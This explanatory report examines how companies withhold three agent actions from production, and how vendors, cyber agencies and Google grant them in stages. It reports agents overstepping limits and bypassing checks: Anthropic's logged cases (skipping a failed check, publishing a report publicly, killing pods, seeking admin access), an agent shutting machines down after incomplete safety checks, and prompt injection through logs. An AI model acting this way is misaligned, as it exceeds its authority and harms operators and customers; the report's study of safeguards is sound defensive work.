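# Which AI-agent actions should stay off-limits in production: unattended deployments, cross-tenant data movement and autonomous incident repair

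## The three actions and the controls that already govern them

In software operations, an AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Companies use agents to write code, read logs and measurements from running systems, and work out why something has broken. Much of this work happens close to *production*, the live systems and data that customers depend on, rather than the test and staging copies, where a mistake does little harm. Companies that allow this often still withhold three actions from agents: releasing a change to production with no person approving or watching it, moving one customer's data into another customer's space, and repairing an outage without asking first.

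Companies had rules about all three actions long before language models, and vendors have mostly applied those rules to agents. We can illustrate the limits with an ordinary working day at an invented company that sells invoicing software to a few hundred businesses, all of which share the same servers.

### From a line of code to a release

An engineer at the company wants to fix how the software rounds sales tax. The company keeps the code in a repository, which records every version, and the engineer works on a branch, a separate copy that customers never use. When the fix is ready, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. A colleague reads it, automated tests run, and someone merges it. A fixed program called a release pipeline then builds the software and puts it into production.

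The pipeline usually starts with a *canary release*, which sends a small share of traffic to the new version and stops if the measurements worsen. Google's *Canarying Releases* requires the deployment to be partial, limited in time and accompanied by an evaluation. If two percent of invoices pass through the new tax code and errors climb, the pipeline performs a *rollback*, returning the system to the earlier version, and most customers never notice. *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists canaries and feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release) as ways to limit the damage from a defect.

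An agent can already do a good part of this. GitHub, where many companies keep their code, sells a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent. It writes the change, can push only to the branch it is working on, and opens a draft pull request. It cannot mark the draft as ready for review, approve it or merge it; a human has to review and merge it. By default, even the automated workflows that test the agent's code wait for a person to approve them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. That wait slows the agent down, and in March 2026 GitHub let administrators waive it, as announced in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

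Agents now also carry out some of the checks themselves. In June 2026, AWS (2026) added a preview feature to its operations agent, AWS DevOps Agent, that reviews code changes for release readiness and runs release tests. The resulting report recommends an action, and AWS's *What's new* lists "Deploy with Caution" and "BLOCK" among the possible values. GitHub's separate review tool went further in September. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes a judgment on whether the change is ready. This judgment does not itself count towards the approvals a repository requires, but customers can turn on a further setting that lets Copilot submit an approval that does. A repository that requires only one approval could therefore get it from Copilot.

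An *unattended deployment* is a change to production that an agent releases without a person approving or watching that change. A release narrowly meets this definition if an agent writes the tax fix, a reviewing agent gives the one required approval, and the first agent merges the fix at two in the morning, after which the pipeline sends it to customers. If an engineer reads and merges the same fix in the evening and the pipeline releases it overnight with nobody watching, the deployment is not unattended, because a person approved that particular change.

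### Many customers on one system

Each business that buys the invoicing software is a *tenant* of a system that many customers share. AWS describes three common ways to keep tenants' data apart. In the "silo" arrangement, each tenant has its own database. In the "bridge" arrangement, tenants share a database, but each has its own schema, a separate set of tables. In the "pool" arrangement, tenants share the tables too, so one business's invoices can sit in the row next to a competitor's, and the database engine controls row by row what each caller may see.

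AWS's *Tenant isolation* treats the separation of tenants as distinct from general security. A customer can log in with a valid password and still have no right to another customer's data. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* calls crossing this boundary in any form a "potentially un-recoverable event" for the business. Even if the company deletes a leaked price list, a competitor who has read it still knows the prices.

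Agents read across this boundary all the time, because diagnosis requires it. An agent diagnosing slow invoices reads the logs, which contain whatever the developers wrote into them. AWS warns that DevOps Agent does not filter personal information from summaries of its findings, and advises customers to redact such data before it reaches the logs. AWS confines the agent to an "Agent Space", a defined set of accounts and resources, but that boundary separates teams and environments. If all the invoicing company's tenants are in one account, the Agent Space does not separate the two bakeries' data.

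*Cross-tenant data movement* is copying or sending data from one tenant's space into another's, whether or not a database is copied. A borderline case that counts is an agent answering the second bakery's support question by pasting in an error line from the first bakery's logs that includes a customer's name. An agent that copies all of the first bakery's invoices from the shared database to a dedicated one, because the bakery has outgrown the shared one, falls just outside the definition. It copies far more data, but the data stay with their owner.

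### When something breaks

Microsoft sells a comparable agent called Azure SRE Agent. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping live services running.) Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes an imagined outage in which a paging service reports high memory use on a production server at 3:47 a.m. The agent acknowledges the alert. It finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours and is at 94%, that there were no recent releases, and that a restart resolved a similar incident. It then posts a proposal to restart the service, with the evidence and Approve and Deny buttons. The engineer on call presses Approve, the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%.

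The restart is a *mitigation*, an action that stops the harm of an outage whether or not anyone knows the cause. Engineers normally use a written review afterwards, called a postmortem, to investigate why memory began climbing. The lasting repair goes through the same pull request and canary as any other change.

Agents can read, draft and propose at each of these stages. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a read-only system at Google that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person and has about two minutes to gather recent releases, similar past incidents and possible causes. Another Google tool files the follow-up tasks from a postmortem and assigns them to engineers. Between the alert and the postmortem, a third agent, AI Operator, investigates the incident and picks a mitigation. When it cannot find the cause, it hands the incident and its full investigation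 history to a human.

*Autonomous incident repair* means that an agent chooses and carries out a fix during an outage without prior human approval. The restart at 3:47 narrowly falls outside this definition because someone pressed Approve, but it would qualify if the same agent had been running in what Microsoft calls autonomous mode. Google already allows autonomous repair for minor incidents, under a scale of autonomy levels, while a human still approves AI Operator's mitigations for critical operations.

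According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, the agent defaults to review mode, in which it must ask before acting, but each incident response plan defaults to autonomous mode. Microsoft nevertheless recommends review mode for production incidents. The autonomous default is less alarming than it sounds because the agent starts with read-only permissions. Until an administrator grants it more, it must request temporary access before changing anything, whatever the mode.

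A single agent action can be both a deployment and a repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want agents to write and release a targeted patch during an incident, which they call fixing forward. If no person approves the patch, the controls on unattended deployment and autonomous repair both apply.

### Never, not yet, and only with approval

The simplest distinction is between reading and writing. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* that every task in a cloud ends as a call to the provider's interface, however the user started it. Some calls only retrieve information, while others create, update or destroy a resource. A company can therefore control the calls themselves without guessing what the agent is trying to do.

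It is harder to tell from the call whether an action is *reversible*, meaning that its effects can be fully undone within a known time. Yang and colleagues give two example updates to a virtual machine (a rented computer that exists as software). The first attaches another disk while the machine runs. The second changes the machine's type from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper kind that the provider can take back. This is a one-word edit, but it requires destroying the machine and building a new one.

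Companies also differ in how firmly they withhold an action, and three terms distinguish the cases. A *forbidden* action is one the agent may never perform, even with approval. A *deferred* action is off-limits until some condition is met. A *gated* action is available, but a person or a program must approve it each time.

AWS DevOps Agent has supplied an example of each. In June 2026 its tools could open tickets and support cases but change nothing else. In hindsight, writing was deferred, because on 25 August AWS introduced "directed actions", operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Those that create or modify resources are off by default, and a customer who turns them on must still approve each one, so writing became gated. AWS has kept adding features since, but its *Document history*, with entries up to 11 November 2026, records no change that lifts the approval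 requirement. Deletion is forbidden, and the agent refuses to delete a database or server even if the customer's permissions allow it and the operator has approved. Microsoft's agent also never runs delete commands and tells the user to do the deletion manually.

Three days after the launch, Takayama (2026), an engineer writing on the Japanese developer blog Classmethod, tested the gate in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. In the first demonstration, Takayama deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but could not carry it out because the necessary operation was missing from the list of actions AWS supports. In the second, which involved a network fault, the agent asked for approval to add a route, Takayama approved it, and the application recovered.

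The permissions behind that button work in two layers. The customer gives the agent a role, and AWS's ready-made policy for that role allows nearly everything except services that manage identities and credentials. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) describes the policy's purpose as "operator-approved mutations", and AWS calls the role a ceiling. When the operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation on the approved resources, and the agent can do only what both the role and these credentials allow.

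It is unclear from Takayama's account whether the firewall rule in the first test was forbidden or deferred, and the refusal looks the same to the user either way. A deferred action can be allowed once there is better evidence or a better safeguard, but a forbidden one stays off-limits regardless. The argument that agents are not yet reliable enough therefore supports deferring an action, but is not by itself a reason to forbid it permanently.

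### What changes when a model chooses

For many years, software has changed production systems with nobody watching. AWS's *New Amazon Builders’ Library Article* (2020) announced an article by Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, on how the company continuously deploys software "hands-off". AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* (2022) recommends pipelines that run tests, check for anomalies, and halt before production or roll the change back automatically if they find a problem. AWS recommends this because people make mistakes when they deploy by hand. Simple supervisor programs have restarted crashed services for even longer.

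In all these cases, an engineer wrote down the condition and the response in advance, and a colleague could review both once for every later run. An agent chooses its response after the alert fires. Microsoft advertises this difference, saying "Scripts are rigid", whereas its agent may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another, because the evidence differs. This is an advantage when a script's author didn't foresee the situation, but it also means that nobody can review the agent's decision before the alert fires.

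Testing an agent is also less informative than testing a deterministic script. A script does the same thing whenever it meets the same conditions, but an agent may not. To allow for this variation, Yang and colleagues gave agents each virtual-machine setup task eight times, with different prompts. Such a test produces a success rate, which doesn't establish what the agent will do in a particular outage.

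A script searches a log for a pattern and ignores the rest, but a language model reads the whole text. An attacker who can write to a log or to a label on a cloud resource can therefore plant instructions for the agent there, which is called *prompt injection*. When AWS warned of this in June, the first safeguard it named was that the agent had almost no write access. Since August, that safeguard has applied only to customers who leave directed actions switched off. The others depend on the approval step for much of that protection.

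A company can still combine the two kinds of automation. At Google, an agent cannot itself run the command to drain a cell (take a group of servers out of service by steering traffic away). It sends a request to a fixed program, which checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity, enforces rate limits and performs a *dry run*, which reports what would change without changing it. The capacity checks and rate limits are the same for agents and humans. If an agent has asked to act alone and the risk looks elevated, the program sends the request to an engineer for approval.

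## The case for withholding these actions for now

Six government cyber agencies have made the fullest case for withholding these actions until agents and the methods for testing them improve. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber defence agency, announced guidance it had written with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Vendors have built similar limits into their default settings, even though they profit from giving agents more to do.

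### What the agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies, advises organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also suggests asking whether a simpler tool would do the job, or whether the job needs doing at all.

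They sort the dangers into five categories. *Privilege risks* arise when an agent has more access than its task needs. A user with few rights can then get the agent to do things the user isn't allowed to do, which is known as the confused deputy problem. On the invoicing company's shared system, this could expose one tenant's data to another. *Design and configuration risks* include checking an agent's permissions only at start-up. *Behaviour risks* arise when an agent reaches a goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require reboots. *Structural risks* come from connecting many agents and tools, which lets one error spread through all of them. *Accountability risks* arise when several agents contribute to an outcome and nobody can establish which one caused the error.

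The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies' examples are system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records. A reset is a common repair, and egress covers some kinds of data movement. Software releases are not among the examples, but an unattended release to every customer would be hard to call low-risk. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept agreement among several agents instead of a person's approval.

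They also ask organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility. They advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and evaluation methods mature.

This amounts to deferring the three actions and requiring human approval for any high-impact action a company still allows. The agencies recommend giving an agent more autonomy in phases as evaluation supports it, and reducing its autonomy after failures. They set no threshold for either, so a company cannot tell from the guidance when to end the deferral. The guidance offers expert judgment about what could go wrong but no evidence of how often it does, because its scenarios are invented and it gives no count of real accidents.

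### What products allow by default

Anthropic has removed most approval prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code, but still restricts its access to production. In the agent's *auto mode*, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier had more than twenty block rules at launch, covering production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside the company. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

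Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August, as announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It later became the default on every plan. Anthropic says the classifier now also blocks commands that tear down infrastructure, changes to production feature flags, and merges of pull requests that no human has approved. When a script runs Claude Code unattended, recent versions start in manual mode and refuse any action that would need approval, unless the company using it has approved that action in advance.

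The user can clear most of these blocks by describing the exact action. In an example from Anthropic, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not. Production deployments and mass deletion work the same way. No instruction clears the block on sending sensitive data outside the company. To send such data, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

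These rules do not quite match the three actions. The ban on sending data out covers data that leaves the company's boundary, but two tenants' data usually sit inside that boundary, so the classifier may not flag a transfer from one bakery's records to the other's as a leak. A company can reduce that risk by listing its sensitive data locations and who may see the data in each. Auto mode also now lets the agent push to a repository's main branch, which the launch rules blocked. If a company's pipeline releases whatever reaches that branch, the push starts a deployment unless the company's branch protection stops it.

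AWS DevOps Agent mostly proposes actions rather than executing them. When an alert fires, it investigates and reports a probable cause. According to AWS, it then writes a plan to fix the problem, check that the fix worked and revert it if necessary. If the code needs changing, a second agent can write the fix. In a sample workflow from AWS, that agent opens a pull request, a developer reviews and merges it, and the pipeline deploys the change.

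Before the agent can change live resources, a customer has to switch on the directed actions that AWS introduced in August and approve each one. Takayama lists two actions, besides deletion, that the agent refuses even with approval: altering the permissions boundary that constrains it, and passing a role (a set of permissions) to another service, because it could gain wider powers that way. An older copy of the AWS documentation advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions. By October, AWS was offering a template for setting up the role that the agent needs to make changes.

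The two products' defaults in late 2026 compare as follows.

| Action | Claude Code in auto mode | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing to production | Gated: the user must name the deployment | Gated: in the sample workflow, a developer merges the fix |
| Changing live infrastructure during an outage | Gated for protected resources | Deferred until the customer switches it on, then gated |
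| Deleting cloud resources | Gated: the user must name what to delete | Forbidden |
| Sending sensitive data outside the company | Forbidden | Gated, if AWS supports the operation |

Defaults do not show what companies do in practice. Dynatrace surveyed 919 leaders and reportedly found that people checked 69% of the decisions agents made. That suggests human checking is common, but the figure covers agents' decisions in general and does not measure how many companies withhold releases, tenants' data or repairs from agents. Dynatrace also sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in the supervision of agents.

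Individual developers are often less strict. In June 2026, before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends that mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, but the usage figures do not separate those sessions from ones that could reach production. Anthropic presents four customers as successes and says that people review the agents' finished pull requests at two of them, Adobe and Nuro. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work through the night and people review the results in the morning.

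### Four reasons to wait

The argument for waiting is that agents sometimes exceed their task, they act faster than people can intervene, some of the resulting losses are permanent, and nobody can yet measure how often this will happen.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour and cites cases in which agents deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. It calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but takes a step the user would not have approved. In an example adapted from the log, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with a flag that skipped the check. Anthropic says dangerous actions can also result from prompt injection and from honest mistakes, such as taking a shared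 resource for a test one.

In August 2026 Anthropic described three further cases from inside the company, all of which the classifier blocked:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude attempted to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
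- A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude reached for a role with full administrative control of the account.

Anthropic published these cases to show that the classifier works, and an automated gate did stop all three. The cases are good evidence that a capable agent will attempt such actions during ordinary work, but they don't show that only a human could have stopped them.

Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The account is second-hand, but shelving a major model is expensive, so the decision is stronger evidence than a warning in a product manual. It also counts against the hope that agents will keep to their task simply because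 models become more capable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed during 2026 that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. People who favour waiting can also point to the accidents involving Replit, Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS, though others blame those on loose permissions.

People may notice such a mistake too late. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, and that long, repetitive logs make it hard to pick out what matters. In the outage at 3:47 a.m., an agent acting alone could finish several steps before the engineer on call opens a laptop.

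Speed matters more because the engineer cannot undo every step. A rollback does not by itself restore invoices that the faulty version has overwritten, and it cannot make a price list confidential again after a competitor has seen it. This is a strong reason to withhold data movement between tenants and any release that changes stored records, but a weak reason to withhold restarts of a service that stores nothing, because an unnecessary restart usually causes only a short interruption.

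A company might still accept a small risk of permanent loss if it knew how small the risk was. The rate of harmful actions in production is the rate at which the agent attempts them, multiplied by the share that the safeguards miss. Anthropic's launch tests estimated only the share missed. The classifier let through about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

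Anthropic has since improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the rate on real traffic.

The attempt rate is harder to estimate because serious overreach is rare. If an agent completes *n* independent tasks without a harmful action, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 300 repairs without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in ten thousand, a company would need about 30,000 such repairs, under conditions like those the agent will meet later. Strictly speaking, the company would have to restart the count with each new version of the model.

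The agencies doubt that current tests can provide this evidence. Results can change with small differences in wording, the tests only partly capture real conditions, and an agent may behave differently during evaluation. In their view, these limits can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

Withholding common, low-stakes actions goes too far, because a large company might perform 300 routine restarts within a few months and could count how many failed. But few companies will move data between tenants often enough to learn the rate of a rare leak, and a single leak may do lasting damage.

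### People make the same mistakes

One objection to withholding these actions is that engineers also delete the wrong database, restart the wrong server and paste one customer's details into another customer's support ticket, so companies should hold agents to the same standard they already apply to staff.

Companies also restrict what their staff can do. A colleague reviews an engineer's tax fix before it reaches customers, and many companies limit who can read tenants' data. Requiring approval for an agent's release is therefore closer to equal treatment than it may seem.

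Differences between agents and people could also justify stricter limits. A manager can ask an engineer why she restarted a server, and she will probably remember the answer next time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that it can be hard to tell which decision in a chain of agents caused the harm, and that controls designed for people do not always work for agents. Errors may also be more correlated when many companies run the same model, because an attack that works on one company's agent may work on the others'.

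None of this shows that an agent makes more harmful mistakes than an engineer with the same access. Anthropic still tells customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice relies on reviewers being more attentive than the people in Anthropic's own experiment, who missed most of the dangerous commands in approval prompts.

Waiting also has drawbacks, which differ between the three actions. The agencies weigh resilience against efficiency gains. That suits most releases, because the company loses only a few hours if the tax fix waits until morning. During an outage, however, the delay itself harms customers. A fast repair is then a form of resilience, so weighing resilience against efficiency does not settle whether an agent should be allowed to make it. The bakery's move to its own database can almost always wait until somebody has checked where the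 invoices are going.

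## The case for granting them in stages

Google's reliability engineers think a company can give agents some of these powers if it grants one kind of action at a time, and only after the agent has a record of choosing that action correctly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain this view most fully in *AI in SRE*, which Google introduced in a blog post on 28 May 2026. They accept much of the case for waiting, including that an agent's mistake in production can spread faster and do more damage than a person's, but they don't think people can keep approving every action.

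### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Engineering organisations aim to quadruple the number of code changes they produce as agents start to plan, write, review and submit code, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. If an engineer at the invoicing company spends two and a half hours a day reading five pull requests, reading twenty would take ten hours. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect tired reviewers to start approving changes they have barely read, at which point the approval no longer protects anyone.

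In an episode of Google's *SRE Prodcast*, Vasa Krishnamoorthy, who heads web foundations at Pinterest, also says that when code takes little effort to produce, review and automated testing become new bottlenecks. Krishnamoorthy still considers human accountability for quality essential.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies before an agent writes any code. They also want the agent that writes the code strictly isolated from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that the tests don't repeat mistaken assumptions in the code. A company that lets Copilot approve code that Copilot wrote would have to show that the writing and reviewing agents are separate enough.

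The same argument applies to outages. Google wants to hold the cost of operations steady while development speeds up fourfold, and it concludes that agents must carry out repairs as well as recommend them. In *STRATUS*, academic researchers Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that clouds have grown so large that repair work which depends on people struggles to keep pace.

This is a good reason to change how people supervise software, but it rests on targets and projections. Google has not published data on how much worse its reviewers perform as volume rises. A company could also release less code. One whose output has barely grown has less reason to give up approvals. Google sees no need for AI where ordinary automation already works.

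Faster releases also weaken rollback, one of the main safeguards for unattended deployment. If the invoicing company's agent merges a faulty tax fix at nine and thirty other changes follow by noon, rolling back to the version from before nine also removes those thirty changes, perhaps including a security patch. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem. They recommend switching off the faulty code with a feature flag or releasing a targeted patch. A company that relies on rollback to make unattended releases safe should check that it still works at the planned release rate.

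### Five levels of autonomy

Google's scale describes who does each part of the work when something goes wrong.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves the fix | Carries it out | Directs a repair with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
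| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

In the 3:47 a.m. outage, an L1 agent would suggest a restart and the engineer would perform it. An L2 agent would perform the restart once the engineer approved it. An L3 agent would perform it without approval, so the engineer could stay asleep and read about it in the morning. If the restart failed, an L4 agent would try something else, reverse any step that made matters worse, and continue until the service was stable.

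Moving from L0 to L1 mostly requires tools that can monitor and investigate, and people who use them. For L2, a company also needs confidence that the agent proposes the right actions, and a safe way for it to carry them out.

The step from L2 to L3 is critical because a person no longer approves each change as it happens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues allow it only for specific, well-defined scenarios. The agent must first show a sustained and statistically significant success rate against past incidents that people have verified, and the standard of proof rises with the risk of the action. They do not publish a pass mark. To reach L4, an agent must be able to handle changing, multi-step situations that no simple playbook covers.

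An agent's level varies by action. It might restart a stateless service at L3 but still need approval to drain a cell. An agent that normally acts alone also falls back to L2 when it fails a safety check.

### Draining a cell, step by step

Google bases the levels on three principles, which it calls the "Safety Trifecta". *Transparency* means an agent logs the signals it used, the explanations it considered, its reasons for choosing an action and its confidence. *Real-time risk evaluation* means software assesses each proposed action against current conditions, such as releases in progress, other incidents and the time of day. *Progressive authorisation* means agents need human approval at first and receive more autonomy later.

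Suppose AI Operator, Google's incident-response agent, detects that one cell is returning errors and decides to drain it. The agent has its own identity, separate from any engineer's, and receives access only when it needs it. If an agent ran with its developer's standing credentials, one bad prompt could bring down servers worldwide.

AI Operator sends its request to Actus, the fixed program that guards Google's production tools. Actus offers a curated list of permitted mitigations, fills in the request's missing details and turns it into a concrete plan. Besides the dry run, it confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions under way.

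The capacity check tests whether the remaining cells can absorb the load from a drained one. If ten equal cells each run at 70% of capacity, draining one raises the other nine to about 78%, so the drain can go ahead. At a peak of 92%, the same drain would overload them by pushing them to about 102%. Rate limits stop a series of individually safe drains from emptying too many cells.

Actus lets an L3 action proceed if the checks pass, but lowers it to L2 if the risk is elevated. After the drain, Actus checks whether the operation succeeded, while AI Operator waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If the alert doesn't clear, the agent investigates again and looks for another mitigation.

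Two further controls limit a run of bad decisions. Circuit breakers automatically stop an agent caught in a loop or using too many resources. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

Most of these protections do not depend on the agent's judgment. Google wants no production tool to be able to cause a total outage on its own. That partly addresses the worry about unpredictable models. However, the capacity check confirms only that the remaining cells can survive the drain, so an agent that has misread the outage could still pass it and drain a healthy cell for no benefit.

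### How Google scores an agent

Google checks whether an agent diagnoses incidents correctly by comparing it with the company's own engineers. A system called IRM-Analyzer reads the chat messages, notes and commands from a past incident and reconstructs what the responders did, in order. The reconstruction might show that an engineer restarted a task, saw no improvement and then drained a cell.

Google grades the resulting test data as Bronze, Silver or Gold. Software labels the Bronze data by rules of thumb. It also labels the Silver data, but Google calibrates those labels against the Gold data, which human experts have verified. To keep the Gold set varied, Google regularly picks incidents from different categories for people to check.

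Wrong labels can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose an agent's repair matches the label in 95 of 100 incidents, and experts then find that a tenth of the matching labels were wrong. The agent was right in only about 86 of those 95 incidents, though it may also have been right in some of the five where it disagreed with the label. Precision is the share of an agent's proposed repairs that are correct, and Google uses the Gold data to estimate this gap between observed and true precision.

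Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. A fixed program grades the final repair, which must match the verified answer exactly. An answer of "roll back" earns no credit unless it also names the right program and version. This strict test suits the decision about L3 because a vague suggestion is useless when nobody is there to interpret it.

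Google collects many of the verified answers during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests which action fixed it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This saves effort, but an engineer who accepts a suggestion without checking it could put a wrong answer into the Gold set. The test also measures agreement with what people did, which may not have been the best available repair.

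### What Google's agents do alone

AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, and the paper rates it L3 for minor incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not list the mitigations it may perform without approval or say how often those succeed. They ultimately want agents to repair routine incidents alone, such as local capacity shortages and known, temporary task failures. In *Agents in Action*, Peetz and Medrano Llamas describe a similar goal, in which agents handle routine capacity alerts, stuck releases and noisy, low-impact tickets.

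Google's other accounts from 2026 are more cautious. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026), published in January, describes a command-line agent that needs an engineer to confirm every change. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas expected this requirement to change as confidence in the agents grew. Matt Zelesko, the head of Google's reliability teams, said of mitigation that "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point" in Google's *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, an interview released two days before the blog post. He added that Google allows agents only a fairly limited set of actions in production. Yet in the blog post, Malesevic and Heiser, who also co-wrote the paper, report that agents mitigate some issues autonomously.

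Differences in scope may explain some of this. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a different tool, and Zelesko may have been giving the general rule without its exceptions. Google may also have recorded the interview well before releasing it. On the cautious reading, Google's agents make a few low-risk repairs on their own and people approve the rest.

The time savings that Google has published also come mainly from tools that assist people. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and that dashboards assembled for the particular incident cut it by about 44% where Google supports them. They place both tools at L1 and give no comparable figure for L3, so the extra benefit of removing the approval step is unclear.

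### Microsoft's two modes

Microsoft sells a simpler version of the same idea in its Azure SRE Agent. The agent's review mode resembles Google's L2, and its autonomous mode resembles L3. Customers choose the mode separately for each incident response plan and scheduled task. For example, the invoicing company could let the agent restart a test server without approval but have an administrator approve every change to the live one.

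Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode and watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks. If they always approve a certain kind of proposal, they can switch that trigger to autonomous. This is much weaker evidence than Google asks for. An alert that fires three times a week produces twelve proposals in four weeks, and even if all twelve were right, the true error rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. An unbroken run of approvals may also mean that nobody was reading the proposals closely.

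Customers can widen the agent's permissions in stages too. Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource and moving up to a group of resources for production work. It reserves subscription-wide access, which can cover everything a company runs on Azure, for development and testing. The agent cannot modify resources a customer has locked as read-only, and it never runs commands on Key Vault, the service that stores passwords and keys.

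In review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, according to Microsoft. The agent can send an email or post to the chat service Teams without approval. Review mode would therefore not stop it from emailing one bakery's invoices to the other, which would be cross-tenant data movement. Customers can close this gap with separate rules that allow, deny or require approval for individual tools. Microsoft gives "ask before deployments" as an example.

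Microsoft's engineers would like fewer agent actions to need human approval. If people must approve every meaningful step, they argue, "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". They are building a guard, separate from the agent, that scores each proposed action by the operation, the target and the evidence. The agent could restart a spare test machine without approval if the evidence showed that it had stopped responding. The same command would need a person's approval if it targeted a critical database or relied on an outdated measurement. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design. For now, they describe a simpler boundary in production that requires human approval for every change.

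That boundary is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's headline figures. In August, Microsoft (2026) reported that the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. Many of those incidents may have needed no change, such as false alarms or faults that cleared on their own. Earlier in the year, Microsoft reported that its agents had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents, while another Microsoft post described 35,000 as "handled autonomously". None of these figures measures how many changes an agent made to production without approval, which is the number that matters for granting autonomy.

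### A record made of common incidents

The main weakness of granting powers in stages is that an agent's record consists mostly of common incidents. Suppose a restart is the right response to 99% of the invoicing company's high-memory alerts. In the other 1%, the service is holding unsaved invoices, and a restart destroys them. An agent that always restarts would score 99%. A test set of 200 such alerts would contain two of the dangerous ones on average, and about 13% of such sets would contain none.

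Google samples varied incidents for the Gold set, which helps with this. The nightly tests use recent incidents, though, so a failure that occurs once every few years may rarely appear in them. A familiar action can also be dangerous under certain conditions. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas point out that a rollback is generally safe, but not while a service is receiving new configuration settings.

Microsoft describes an agent that wrongly relied on a past success. The company's engineers had told it to shut down and release virtual machines only after five safety checks, but during one run the logging service failed after the third. The agent should have stopped and asked for help, but it matched the situation to an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead. The approval policy also did not cover the path it took. More successful shutdowns in the agent's history would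 not have prevented this, and might have made the false match more likely.

Google defends L3 on the grounds that it covers only bounded scenarios and that AI Operator hands unfamiliar incidents to a person. That works if the agent or Actus recognises that an incident is unfamiliar. A fixed rule would have helped in Microsoft's case, because a program can easily detect that only three of five checks finished, but it is much harder to write a rule for a danger nobody has foreseen.

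Engineers can look for such dangers without waiting for an accident. Zelesko calls availability a trailing indicator and risks a leading one, and recommends methods such as STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis). In STPA, people work out how a system could get out of control even when every component works. At the invoicing company, the analysis might reveal the unsaved invoices before a restart destroyed them. STPA takes a lot of human effort today, and Zelesko imagines agents eventually doing much of it.

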